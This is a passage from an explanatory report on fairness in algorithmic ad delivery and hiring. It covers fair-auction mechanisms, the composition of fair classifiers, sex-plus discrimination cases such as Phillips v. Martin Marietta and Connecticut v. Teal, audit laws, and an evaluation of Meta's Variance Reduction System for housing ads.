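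Dwork and Ilvento conclude that nobody can certify a classifier as fair or unfair without knowing the context it operates in. This dependence is also a practical risk, because if the home-goods seller left the market, the thinned classifier would suddenly favour new mothers ten to one. Dwork and Ilvento suggest supplying each classifier with a description of the conditions it was built for, such as who is likely to reach it and in what order. But that description could expose private information, and competitors may not want to provide it.

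### Auctions designed to be fair

A platform can also change how it uses bids to choose which advertisements people see. Work on this usually starts from individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances. An ordinary auction can violate this requirement over trivial differences. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, describe two similar candidates and two job advertisers. Each advertiser values a different candidate slightly more than its competitor does. Because the highest bid wins, the candidates see advertisements for entirely different jobs.

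Their alternative gives every advertisement a share of the probability. It begins by assigning the whole slot to each advertiser, which is impossible, and then takes probability away until the total is 1, taking more from those with lower bids. If every advertiser's values for two people differ by at most a factor of λ, the two people's chances of seeing any given advertisement differ by at most

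1 − 1/λ^(2ℓ),

where the platform chooses ℓ, and a smaller ℓ means stricter fairness. With ℓ set to 1 and bids within 10 percent of each other, the limit is about 17 percentage points. The method then keeps at least three quarters of the value that advertisers would get from the ordinary auction, however many of them take part. In tests on auction data from Yahoo, it kept over 90 percent for a wide range of settings.

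New mothers fall outside this protection because the home-goods seller values them differently from other women. If it values a new mother ten times as much as another woman, λ is 10 and the formula permits a difference of 99 points. Chawla and Jagadeesan intend advertisers to be responsible for bidding fairly and the auction only for not adding unfairness. But the seller's bids may be fair by the standards of selling household goods. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) extends the method to pages with several advertising slots and still requires non-discriminatory bids.

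*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019), an earlier study, directly addresses competition between different kinds of advertiser, and mentions parents who miss job advertisements because they are shown advertisements for children's products instead. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan argue against the obvious rule of equal treatment within every category. They imagine a "jack of all trades" who suits all c categories of advertisement, and c specialists who each suit one. Each advertiser values the jack and its own specialist at 1 and everyone else at 0.

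The jack has only one slot, so their chances across all categories add up to at most 1. Under equal treatment, no specialist can have a better chance in their own category than the jack does, so the specialists' chances also add up to at most 1. The total value is therefore at most 2, whereas an unrestricted auction would achieve c + 1, where c is the number of categories. With nine categories, the rule would lose 80 percent of the value without benefiting the jack, and most specialists would rarely see the advertisements they want. RandomizeThenClassify has the same limit because it also guarantees equal treatment in every category.

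Chawla and colleagues propose letting users choose the categories they care about. The platform guarantees that each user sees at least as many advertisements from those categories, taken together, as any other user. A second mechanism divides the slots within each category, so that two similar people who both choose jobs see a similar mix of well-paid and badly paid jobs. A new mother who chose only jobs would be well protected without the platform having to know that she was a mother.

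A new mother who chose both jobs and household goods might still see no job advertisements. The guarantee covers her two categories combined, and in the simplest version of the mechanism, the highest bidder among the chosen categories takes the slot. The household-goods seller could therefore win every time while the platform still met its guarantee.

### Several lenders and several models

A related failure arises when several organisations make the same kind of decision. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, consider two lenders who each approve creditworthy borrowers at the same rate in both groups. What matters to a borrower is getting at least one offer. If both lenders wrongly refuse a share β of creditworthy borrowers, the gap between the groups in that outcome is

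β(1 − β) × |ρ₀ − ρ₁|,

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ measure how strongly the lenders' decisions about creditworthy borrowers are correlated in each group.

Suppose two lenders each build their own model for the majority but have too little data on a minority, so both buy the same model for that group from another company. Every model wrongly refuses 20 percent. In the minority, both lenders refuse the same people, so 20 percent get no offer. In the majority, the lenders' errors are independent, so only 4 percent get no offer. Each lender passes its audit because its own error rate is the same for both groups, even though the share of people with no offer is 16 percentage points higher in the minority.

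Corrections can create such a gap. Suppose two lenders use the same model for one group, so both wrongly refuse the same 10 percent of its creditworthy borrowers. Each lender wrongly refuses 20 percent of creditworthy borrowers in a second group, but their errors overlap only partly, so 10 percent get no offer from either lender, the same share as in the first group. If both lenders cut their error rate for the second group to 10 percent, each lender's error rates become equal across the groups, but the share with no offer falls below 10 percent in the second group and stays at 10 percent in the first. Nobody in the first group has lost an offer, so the new gap is not by itself a harm.

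Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often this happens using about 890,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The data don't include race or gender, so the researchers compared people with and without mortgages. They trained pairs of simple classifiers and adjusted each one for fairness. With 100,000 training examples, the adjustments widened the joint gap in 30.0, 15.6 and 17.4 percent of runs in three experiments. With 300 examples, they widened it in more than three quarters of runs. In the one run the researchers report in detail, the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

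Similar problems can arise inside a single organisation. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) shows that a fair model and a fair human expert can be unfair in combination when the model passes some cases to the expert, because a classifier that is fair over a whole population may not be fair over the cases it decides. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) applies Dwork and Ilvento's conclusion to systems in which one language model's output becomes another's input.

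Recommendation systems often multiply the scores of several models. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four books, two of them by white authors. One model predicts whether a user will click on a book, and the other predicts the rating it would get.

| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
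| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Either model alone puts a non-white author first and last, with the white authors between them. The product puts both white authors on top.

The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a combination of fair models is itself fair. In one result, a model counts as fair if the two groups have the same median score. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If those logarithms and their sums are distributed symmetrically within each group, each median equals the corresponding mean. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so if the groups have equal medians in each model, they also have equal medians in the total.

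Repairing each component separately may work well enough in real systems to be useful. Wang and colleagues studied a production recommender with three models, measuring how much more accurately it ranked one group's items than the other's. They first simulated the repairs by adjusting the models' scores. Correcting any one model left a gap of at least 0.07, while correcting all three reduced it from 0.155 to about 0.022. When they retrained the models, correcting all three again worked far better than correcting one. This is the best evidence that component-by-component repair can work, but it concerns two groups that the researchers could identify, so it doesn't show how the repairs affect subgroups within either group.

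Repairing every model also takes effort. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Tian, Packer and colleagues, 2023) shows that the effort required by standard approaches grows with the number of groups multiplied by the number of predicted labels, and introduces two techniques that keep it constant.

How well fairness holds when systems interact also depends on how one measures it. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, compares people's chances by ratio instead of difference. When several classifiers decide independently and a person needs only one acceptance, the ratio between two people's chances can't exceed the largest ratio at any single classifier. For the two students whose gap widened when they applied to the same five colleges, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6. When a person needs every acceptance,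 the ratios multiply, so a twofold advantage at each of two stages can become fourfold.

Mossé also suggests comparing groups by the geometric mean of their members' chances, which multiplies the chances together instead of adding them, so high chances for some members can't fully make up for very low chances for others. Suppose the employer's correction leaves new mothers with a 10 percent chance, other women with 60 percent and men with 50 percent. The ordinary averages for women and men are equal, but the geometric mean is about 42 percent for women and 50 percent for men.

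The geometric mean would not detect the cancelling inequalities in the earlier table of race and gender, where the figure is 40 percent for both men and women. It also requires an estimate of each person's chance of getting the positive outcome, but an auditor usually knows only whether they got it. If those outcomes are recorded as ones and zeros, a single refusal makes the geometric mean zero.

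## Phillips v. Martin Marietta and the groups the law lists

In 1966 Martin Marietta, an American defence contractor, refused to hire mothers of young children for a job that went mostly to women. A receptionist told an applicant the rule. Two courts looked at the company's overall figures for women and found no discrimination. The case involved no bias correction or software, but the courts made the same mistake as the gender audit in the mothers example.

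### A good record on women

The applicant, Ida Phillips, had seven children aged 3 to 15. Martin Marietta had advertised 100 openings for assembly trainees, who put together small electronic parts for missiles. The only qualification it listed was a high-school diploma, which Phillips had. The receptionist said the company was not considering women with pre-school-age children, although it employed men with children of that age. Most of these details come from the lawyers' statements in the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, *Ida Phillips vs. Martin Marietta Corporation* (1970).

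Phillips sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The trial judge struck out her complaint about the rule on children, reasoning that Title VII did not cover it. She then had to prove that the company discriminated against women in general, but it had hired 479 women. Women made up 70 to 75 percent of the applicants and 75 to 80 percent of the people hired.

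On those ranges, a woman who applied was between 1 and 1.7 times as likely as a man to get the job. An auditor using New York's formula would have given women an impact ratio of 1.00, and any disparity would have been against men. But the women's rate included mothers of young children, who were hired at a rate of zero. If they made up a fifth of the women who applied (the real share is unknown), the company was hiring the other women at 1.25 times the rate for women as a whole.

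The Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, upheld the decision in May 1969. In the court's view, an employer plainly broke the law only if it discriminated "based solely on" a listed category. Phillips had lost the job because of the "coalescence" of being a woman and having young children, not because of either one alone. Once an employer had shown that it did not discriminate against the listed groups, the court said, it could hire and dismiss other groups for any reason.

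Chief Judge John R. Brown dissented when the Fifth Circuit declined to rehear *Ida Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation* (1969) before the full court. He wrote that nobody "has yet seen a male mother" and warned, "If 'sex plus' stands, the Act is dead." He reasoned that an employer could attach almost any further condition to women, such as a minimum weight of 175 pounds, and then claim to be excluding only the women who failed it.

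The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF) represented Phillips. In its *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (1969), LDF pointed out that a high share of women in a job proves nothing by itself, because the job may attract women or women may tend to be better qualified for it. Without the rule, the share would presumably have been higher still.

At the hearing, Chief Justice Warren Burger said he had assumed that the company hired so many women because they were better with their hands. The company's lawyer replied, to laughter, that saying so would sound like a stereotype. If Burger was right, different stereotypes about women produced both the reassuring hiring figures and the exclusion of mothers.

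### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Phillips in January 1971, in a short unsigned opinion. *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971) held that Title VII did not permit "one hiring policy for women and another for men" when both had pre-school-age children. The Court compared mothers with fathers. It recited the figures for women as a whole but gave them no weight. The U.S. Department of Justice had urged this view in its *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae* (1970), which argued that hiring many women who met the condition did nothing for those who did not.

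But Phillips had not yet won her case. Title VII lets an employer reserve a job for one sex when the business reasonably needs to, which the law calls a "bona fide occupational qualification". The Court suggested that family obligations might justify treating mothers differently if they were "demonstrably more relevant to job performance for a woman than for a man". It had no evidence on this, so it sent the case back for a fuller record.

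Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with sending the case back but objected to the suggestion. He thought the exception could not apply even if the vast majority of mothers had duties at home that interfered with their work and most fathers did not. In his view, an employer could set the same performance standards for everyone and require all parents to arrange care for their children. He feared that the Court was again accepting "ancient canards about the proper role of women". He would have limited the exception to jobs such as acting or modelling, where authenticity requires a particular sex.

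Martin Marietta's actual policy remained in dispute. Its lawyer told the justices that the receptionist had misstated it and that the company hired both mothers and fathers of young children. The lawyer also disowned the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. The case is therefore better authority on the limits of hiring figures as proof than on the company's conduct.

Phillips could sue because someone had told her why the company rejected her. A mother who never sees a job advertisement gets no such explanation and has no particular reason to think the advertisement existed.

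### Why sex-plus compares mothers with fathers

The term "sex plus" first described a gap in the law and later came to name a type of legal claim. Under the usual test, as given by Kolinsky (2012), an employer may not treat women with an additional characteristic worse than men with the same characteristic, or vice versa. In the advertising example, this comparison would show the gap between new fathers and new mothers even after the employer had matched its overall rates for men and women.

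A lawsuit against that employer would still be difficult because the employer doesn't know which women are mothers and has no rule about them. Martin Marietta allegedly applied such a rule.

The comparison doesn't help when mothers and fathers fare equally badly. The government's lawyer, Lawrence Wallace, conceded this at the hearing, telling the justices that Title VII did not forbid an employer to distinguish between parents and other people so long as the distinction fell equally on both sexes. On that reading, Martin Marietta could have answered the sex-plus claim by levelling down, turning away fathers as well.

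Later cases confirm this. *Caregivers as a Class* (Marton, 2025) describes a father who said his employer had dismissed him because he was the main carer for his five-year-old son. He compared himself with a male colleague who had no such duties and had kept his job. In 2011 a federal court in Illinois rejected the claim because he did not allege that the employer treated men and women differently. The comparison might have been good evidence of discrimination against carers, but federal law doesn't list carers as a protected group.

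New mothers have lost on similar grounds. While Diana Piantanida was on maternity leave from a charity, it moved her to a job at about half her former pay, saying it had found that she left 83 donations unacknowledged. She testified that the director had described the new position as one "for a new mom to handle". The Eighth Circuit rejected her claim in *Diana Piantanida v. Wyman Center, Inc.* (1997). The court reasoned that new parents include fathers and people who adopt, so being one is a "gender-neutral status". It called discrimination against new parents potentially "reprehensible" but found that the ban on pregnancy discrimination did not cover it. Piantanida had not argued that the charity treated new fathers better, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a sex-plus claim would have succeeded.

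In 2020, a federal court in New York dismissed a new father's claim against Disney's streaming business. Pospis Law's *Title VII Discrimination Claim, Based on Wife's Pregnancy, Dismissed* (2020) summarises the result as a finding that "New Parent" status is not a protected class.

The test is also hard to apply to characteristics that men don't share. Kolinsky notes that courts accepted "sex plus" claims based on being the parent of small children but rejected those based on breastfeeding.

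Mothers can also bring a claim without finding a father to compare themselves with. Marton recounts the case of a school psychologist whose employer denied her tenure after she had a baby. She was the only psychologist at the school, and 85 percent of its teachers were women, so she could not realistically meet the trial court's demand for a comparable man. In 2004 an appeals court ruled that remarks about motherhood being incompatible with the job could be enough without that comparison. According to guidance from the Center for WorkLife Law, a woman can also compare how her employer treated her before and after she had children.

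This kind of evidence exists only if someone has voiced or acted on an assumption about mothers as workers, and nobody in the advertising example has done so.

The remaining legal theory is disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent. Under this theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it excludes a disproportionate share of a listed group and the employer cannot show that the practice relates to the job. The Supreme Court adopted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, later in 1971. A ban on all parents of young children might fail this test if it excluded many more women than men. But a disparate impact claim requires a gap between listed groups, and a bias correction can remove that gap.

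### When a balanced result follows an unfair exam

The Supreme Court considered such a correction in 1982. Connecticut's welfare department required employees to pass a written exam to become permanent supervisors. Black candidates did worse than white candidates, even though the state had set a low pass mark, apparently to reduce the difference. Four Black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the exam and sued.

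About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed, using what an appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed. The numbers come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al.* (1982), except for the last row and the ratios, which are calculated from its counts.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
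|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion, as a share of all candidates | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |
| Won promotion, as a share of those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% | 2.49 |

The state argued that its "bottom line" was a complete defence because Black candidates had been promoted at a higher rate. The justices rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects "any individual", and that treating some members of a group well does not justify discrimination against others. He cited Phillips as an example. The state would have to show that the exam measured skills the job required.

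As in the mothers example, the correction helped the members of the group who were easiest to include. It raised the chances of the 26 Black candidates who had passed, but not of the 22 who had failed.

Justice Lewis Powell's dissent identifies an awkwardness in the majority's position. The four employees had no direct proof that anyone meant to discriminate against them, so they relied on group figures from the exam. Powell argued that the state should therefore be able to answer with group figures for the whole process. The majority replied, in effect, by treating the exam as a separate barrier that a person has either cleared or not. That reasoning works well for a pass mark but less well for a process that blends many measures into one score, and Powell thought employers who used such a process could still defend themselves with overall group figures.

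Mothers would have trouble using *Teal* against the advertiser for a related reason. The employees in *Teal* could point to one step, controlled by the state, at which a listed group did worse. An advertising auction has no pass mark, and another company places the bids that shut mothers out. A court might treat the auction as a barrier the employer chose, but *Teal* doesn't require it to.

The majority also distinguished what the law requires from how agencies enforce it. Under federal guidelines of the time, agencies usually took no action over one step if the selection process as a whole was balanced. The agencies stressed that this was a way of choosing cases, and that a rejected applicant could still sue. The four-fifths threshold comes from the same guidelines.

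### Whom an auditor has to count

New York City's audit rule for hiring software, Local Law 144, takes its categories from the race, ethnicity and sex data that employers already report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) also requires results for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The audit therefore has a row for Black women, whom the judge in the General Motors case would not consider as a group, but none for mothers.

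New York City's Human Rights Law does explicitly cover caregivers, and Marton holds it up as a model for the rest of the country. An employer in the city therefore cannot legally discriminate against someone for looking after a child, but the auditor of its hiring software does not have to check whether the tool rejects caregivers.

Even the rows the law requires may go unchecked. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

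Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A year earlier, the state had added family responsibilities to the grounds covered by its employment law, so the prohibition could apply to software that disadvantages parents. But the Act doesn't require an audit, so an employer could easily remain unaware that its software disadvantages them.

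No federal employment law names parents or caregivers. The National Women's Law Center (2023) describes sex-plus and stereotyping claims as the ways federal courts have protected them under Title VII. (The Fair Housing Act does cover families with children, but only in housing.)

Federal agencies have also pulled back from disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed agencies to give them low priority, and that September the EEOC told staff to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. Applicants can still bring these cases themselves, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But that right is of little use to a person who never saw the advertisement.

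The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race or age, so the grounds it lists are only examples, but the directives that govern employment are narrower. They count worse treatment linked to pregnancy or maternity leave as sex discrimination, and a 2019 directive protects workers who ask for or take parental leave, but none of them lists parenthood in general as a ground.

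In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice would not combine age and sexual orientation into a new ground when the claimant could prove neither kind of discrimination separately. A 2023 EU directive on equal pay does recognise combinations of sex with other listed grounds. The EU's AI Act classifies software for targeting job advertisements as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the rules don't specify which groups to count.

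Google bans employers from targeting job ads by parental status, but the ban doesn't require anyone to measure which parents see the ads. Meta's system for balancing housing ads measures only gender and estimated race. Several laws and at least one platform's policy mention parental status, but none of the rules described here requires an auditor to count parents.

### Whether the list should stay closed

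One argument for a fixed list is that employers need to know beforehand what the law expects. *Proving Sex-Plus Discrimination* (McAllister, 2020) notes that American law has never made all unfair treatment unlawful. A company that sells hiring software can run New York's calculation before it finds a customer, because it already knows which groups to compare. If the audit covered every socially meaningful group, the company could never be sure that it had finished. A fixed list also prevents an operator from publishing results only for groups that did well.

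Many employers already hold the data for the city's categories, but adding a yes-or-no question about children would split the fourteen combinations of race and sex into twenty-eight groups, some with too few people to support any conclusion.

Privacy seems the most serious of these objections. To count mothers, somebody has to ask applicants whether they have children, or guess. Applicants have good reason to distrust the question. Marton describes a 2024 case in which UPS asked a woman whether she could work long hours with small children, then gave the promotion to a man it had not asked. Some places also restrict the collection of sensitive data.

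Opponents of closed lists can reply that a list provides less certainty than it seems to, because it settles what an auditor must calculate but not whether an employer has broken the law. Martin Marietta and the state of Connecticut both lost in the Supreme Court even though their final figures were better for the listed group than for the comparison group.

Auditing only the listed groups can also change how employers behave, because it rewards them for equalising results across those groups in the easiest way, as in the mothers example.

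Marton objects to the list because of what people learn from it. Women do about two-thirds of unpaid care work in the United States. When the law protects carers only through their sex, they have to keep proving a link between womanhood and caregiving that Marton wants to weaken, and male carers often get no protection. Naming caregivers as a group would protect both sexes and might encourage men to do more of the work. Marton accepts that someone would have to define the group, and she would ideally include anyone who cares for a family member. Such a broad definition would help people who sue but make the group harder to count.

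Separating the groups whose members may complain from the groups an auditor must count resolves part of this disagreement. The arguments about cost and privacy mostly concern counting. Phillips could say that she was a mother, so she didn't need statistics on mothers or a database of who had children. A legislature can therefore let caregivers complain without collecting data from other applicants, as New York City has done. Cost and privacy are decent reasons to limit which groups auditors must count, but they don't justify treating a clean audit as proof that nobody was excluded.

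Some people still won't know that they have anything to complain about, so someone else has to look for the harm. The sensible place to start depends on the system. An employer that competes with baby clothes shops for advertising space could start by checking how the system treats parents, even if no regulator has listed them as a group.

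## Meta's system for balancing housing advertisements by race and gender

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a federal lawsuit over housing advertisements by agreeing to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), software that would adjust who saw the advertisements while they ran. The VRS raised or lowered an advertiser's bids so that the people who saw an advertisement matched its intended audience by race and by gender. This correction resembles the employer's in the mothers example, except that the platform makes it.

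### The lawsuit and the settlement

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Familial status mostly means living with one's children under 18, and also covers anyone who is pregnant.

The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) accused Facebook of discriminating in several ways. Facebook let advertisers choose groups of people to include or exclude, such as "New Moms" and "Moms of preschool kids". In November 2017 it approved rental housing advertisements from advertisers who had asked to exclude mothers and other parents. Facebook also had a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. In 2019 it agreed to stop using sex as an input to this tool for housing advertisements, but in a later test an all-male customer list still produced an audience that was more than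 95 percent male.

The government also objected to how Facebook delivered advertisements after an advertiser had chosen an audience. Facebook's software predicted who was likely to respond to an advertisement and steered it towards them. To test this, the government placed more than 150 advertisements for homes in two adjacent New York towns, one more than 60 percent African American and the other more than 90 percent white. The audience contained equal numbers of Black and white people of similar income, age and sex. Over more than 80,000 showings, Facebook delivered the advertisements for each town disproportionately to users of that town's majority race. The government reported no similar test of delivery to parents.

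Meta denied any wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed and about a millionth of its 2021 advertising revenue. Meta gave up the customer-matching tool for housing ads and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting option that describes a group protected by the Act, including parents. But the two sides agreed to balance the delivery of housing ads only by sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

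### Measuring the imbalance

The system compared two ratios. The eligible ratio describes the people who could have seen the advertisement, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For a group g, it is

eligible ratio = (all advertisements shown to eligible members of g) / (all advertisements shown to the eligible audience),

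counted over those 30 days. People who see more advertisements therefore count for more. Suppose the eligible audience is 100 men who each saw 200 advertisements and 100 women who each saw 300. Women make up half of the people but received 30,000 of the 50,000 showings, so their eligible ratio is 60 percent.

The delivery ratio is the group's share of the showings of the advertisement under examination. Meta then calculated

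variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

adding up the differences for every group. (This is not the variance of statistics textbooks.) It did so once for men and women and again for four racial categories. With invented numbers, the calculation for race could look like this:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 22% | 19% | 51% | 8% |
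| Difference in percentage points | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The differences add up to 14. The formula halves this total because each misplaced showing counts twice, as a surplus in one group and a shortage in another, so the variance is 7 percent. That is the smallest share of showings Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible ratios.

Meta took gender from users' profiles and left people of unknown gender out of the gender calculation. It doesn't have data on most users' race, so it estimated race from surname and postcode using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method gives a probability for each racial group, and Meta assigned each person to the most probable one, with a threshold of 50 percent. These estimates can be wrong, which affects any audit that relies on them.

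Meta also added random noise to its counts to protect users' privacy. It did not publish how much, which makes its figures harder for outsiders to check.

### Changing the bids

Meta's auctions don't simply go to the highest bidder. The winner is the advertisement with the highest

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score,

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The VRS multiplied the bid by a further number. Suppose a landlord's bid is 10, the viewer has a 2 percent chance of clicking and the quality score is 0.05. The total value is 0.25, and a rival with 0.28 wins. If the viewer belongs to a group that has seen too little of the advertisement, a multiplier of 1.2 would raise the landlord's total to 0.29 and win the auction. A multiplier below 1 would make the landlord less likely to reach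 a group that has seen too much of it.

Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues describe Meta's system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained it on past data to choose whether to adjust a bid up or down. It received the latest variance measurement and an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the viewer), but not the viewer's race or gender. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the system kept measuring and correcting throughout a campaign.

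Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta choose the bids. Meta did not tell them what the multiplier was or how much it cost them.

### Coverage targets and the outside reviewer

In the settlement, the Justice Department (2023) and Meta agreed on coverage targets, which set the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance had to be at or below a given limit. Not every advertisement had to be balanced. The targets rose in three stages for advertisements with more than 1,000 showings, and were slightly lower for the wider set of all advertisements with at least 300 showings. The last column gives the final targets for the wider set.

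| Limit on variance | April 2023 | August 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023, 300 or more showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the government had to consent to the choice. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports from June 2023 to October 2024.

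The most detailed criticism of these arrangements is in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which points out that Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse could recalculate the variance and coverage, but it ran no test advertisements, had no access to Meta's internal data and received no information about costs. It therefore checked Meta's arithmetic more than the underlying counts.

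The targets also count showings instead of people. If an advertiser reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, each gender receives 100 showings. If the eligible ratio is 50 percent for each, the variance is zero.

Coverage is also a weak measure because it counts a tiny advertisement as much as a huge one. The final targets let 19 percent of the larger advertisements exceed the 10 percent limit for race. Imana and colleagues examined how much this could matter using a sample of political advertisements, for which Meta publishes figures. The largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of the sample's 1.3 billion showings. Meta could in principle have met its target while leaving most showings uncorrected, but there is no evidence that it did. The Justice Department had announced that the system would operate on all housing advertisements.

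The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. There appears to be no public report of an extension, so Meta is presumably no longer required to run the system and submit to reviews. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system, since neither the company nor the government seems to have announced what would happen after that date.

### Running the same advertisement with and without the correction

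Earlier studies of Facebook's delivery compared different advertisements shown to the same audience. To isolate the effect of the VRS, Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisement with and without it. They turned the VRS on by declaring the advertisement to be about housing.

The researchers used one advertisement for a hair product, which they expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women, and one for golf, which they expected it to show mostly to white men. They also used two for education, one for insurance and one for financial services. None was really about housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing advertisements and might have rejected any that the researchers left undeclared.

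The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and gender. Each list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta reports where an advertisement's viewers live but not their race, so for the race tests the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location.

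Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Six advertisements, each tested for two attributes on three audiences, made 36 pairs. The two copies in a pair went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. This introduced a weakness, because other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

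The VRS clearly reduced variance by race, from above 10 percent in all 18 tests without it to below 10 percent in all 18 with it, and below 5 percent in 15. There was less to correct for gender, since variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 gender tests without the VRS.

Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible ratios to calculate these figures, because only Meta knew them. They used the average delivery ratios of the corrected advertisements, which were 42 percent Black and 58 percent white, and 45 percent male and 55 percent female. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the system met its target on average. Meta's matching of voters to accounts gives the estimate some independent support. Meta could not match every voter, but of those it did match, about 43 percent were Black and 45 percent were male.

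### Fewer people for the same money

The corrected advertisements reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. Most of the cost increase follows from the smaller reach, since reaching 9.82 percent fewer people on a fixed budget would by itself raise the cost per person by about 10.9 percent.

The variance formula does not penalize such a loss, because it contains only shares. Suppose two groups each have an eligible ratio of 50 percent, and an advertisement gets 600 showings to one and 400 to the other. The variance is 10 percent. The platform could bring it to zero by raising the second group to 600, giving each group 500, cutting the first group to 400, or even giving each group 300.

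Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair advertisement. In four of them, both groups being compared lost viewers. These were all three comparisons of men with women and one of Black with white users. The result is worse than ordinary levelling down, in which the less-served group at least stays where it was. In another race comparison, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a corresponding number. (The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, which did not affect their conclusions.)

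The system corrected race and gender at the same time, so these comparisons don't prove that the gender correction caused the loss of viewers. Cutting the number of Black viewers, for example, would remove both men and women. The comparisons still show that a system can meet a fairness target while fewer men and fewer women see the advertisement.

The tests were also limited to small, one-day campaigns in a single state and to two racial groups, whereas Meta's targets covered four. They turned the system on indirectly, by labelling advertisements as housing, so the comparison would include any other difference in how Meta treats housing advertisements. The tests are therefore reasonable evidence that the system reduces reach, but the exact percentage may not hold for a large advertiser selling real homes.

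Imana and colleagues include no response from Meta, and the company does not seem to have published one. Before the evaluation, Timmaraju and colleagues had acknowledged that many definitions of fairness could apply to personalised advertising.

### Job and credit advertisements

The settlement covered only housing, but Meta promised to extend the system to American employment and credit advertisements. Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the same hair advertisement to be about jobs or credit.

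| How the researchers declared the advertisement | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for employment and credit ads was roughly 13 to 18 percent, measured against the estimated eligible ratio of 42 percent. It stayed above the 10 percent limit that Meta had agreed to for housing ads. Meta had no legal duty to meet that limit for employment and credit ads, and it had not published any other limit.

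This test used one advertisement and three audiences, so it doesn't establish how the system performs on job advertisements generally. But the large difference between housing and the other categories suggests that the legal targets had an effect, despite their flaws, and that a job advertiser should not rely on Meta's correction even for race.

### Splitting the budget

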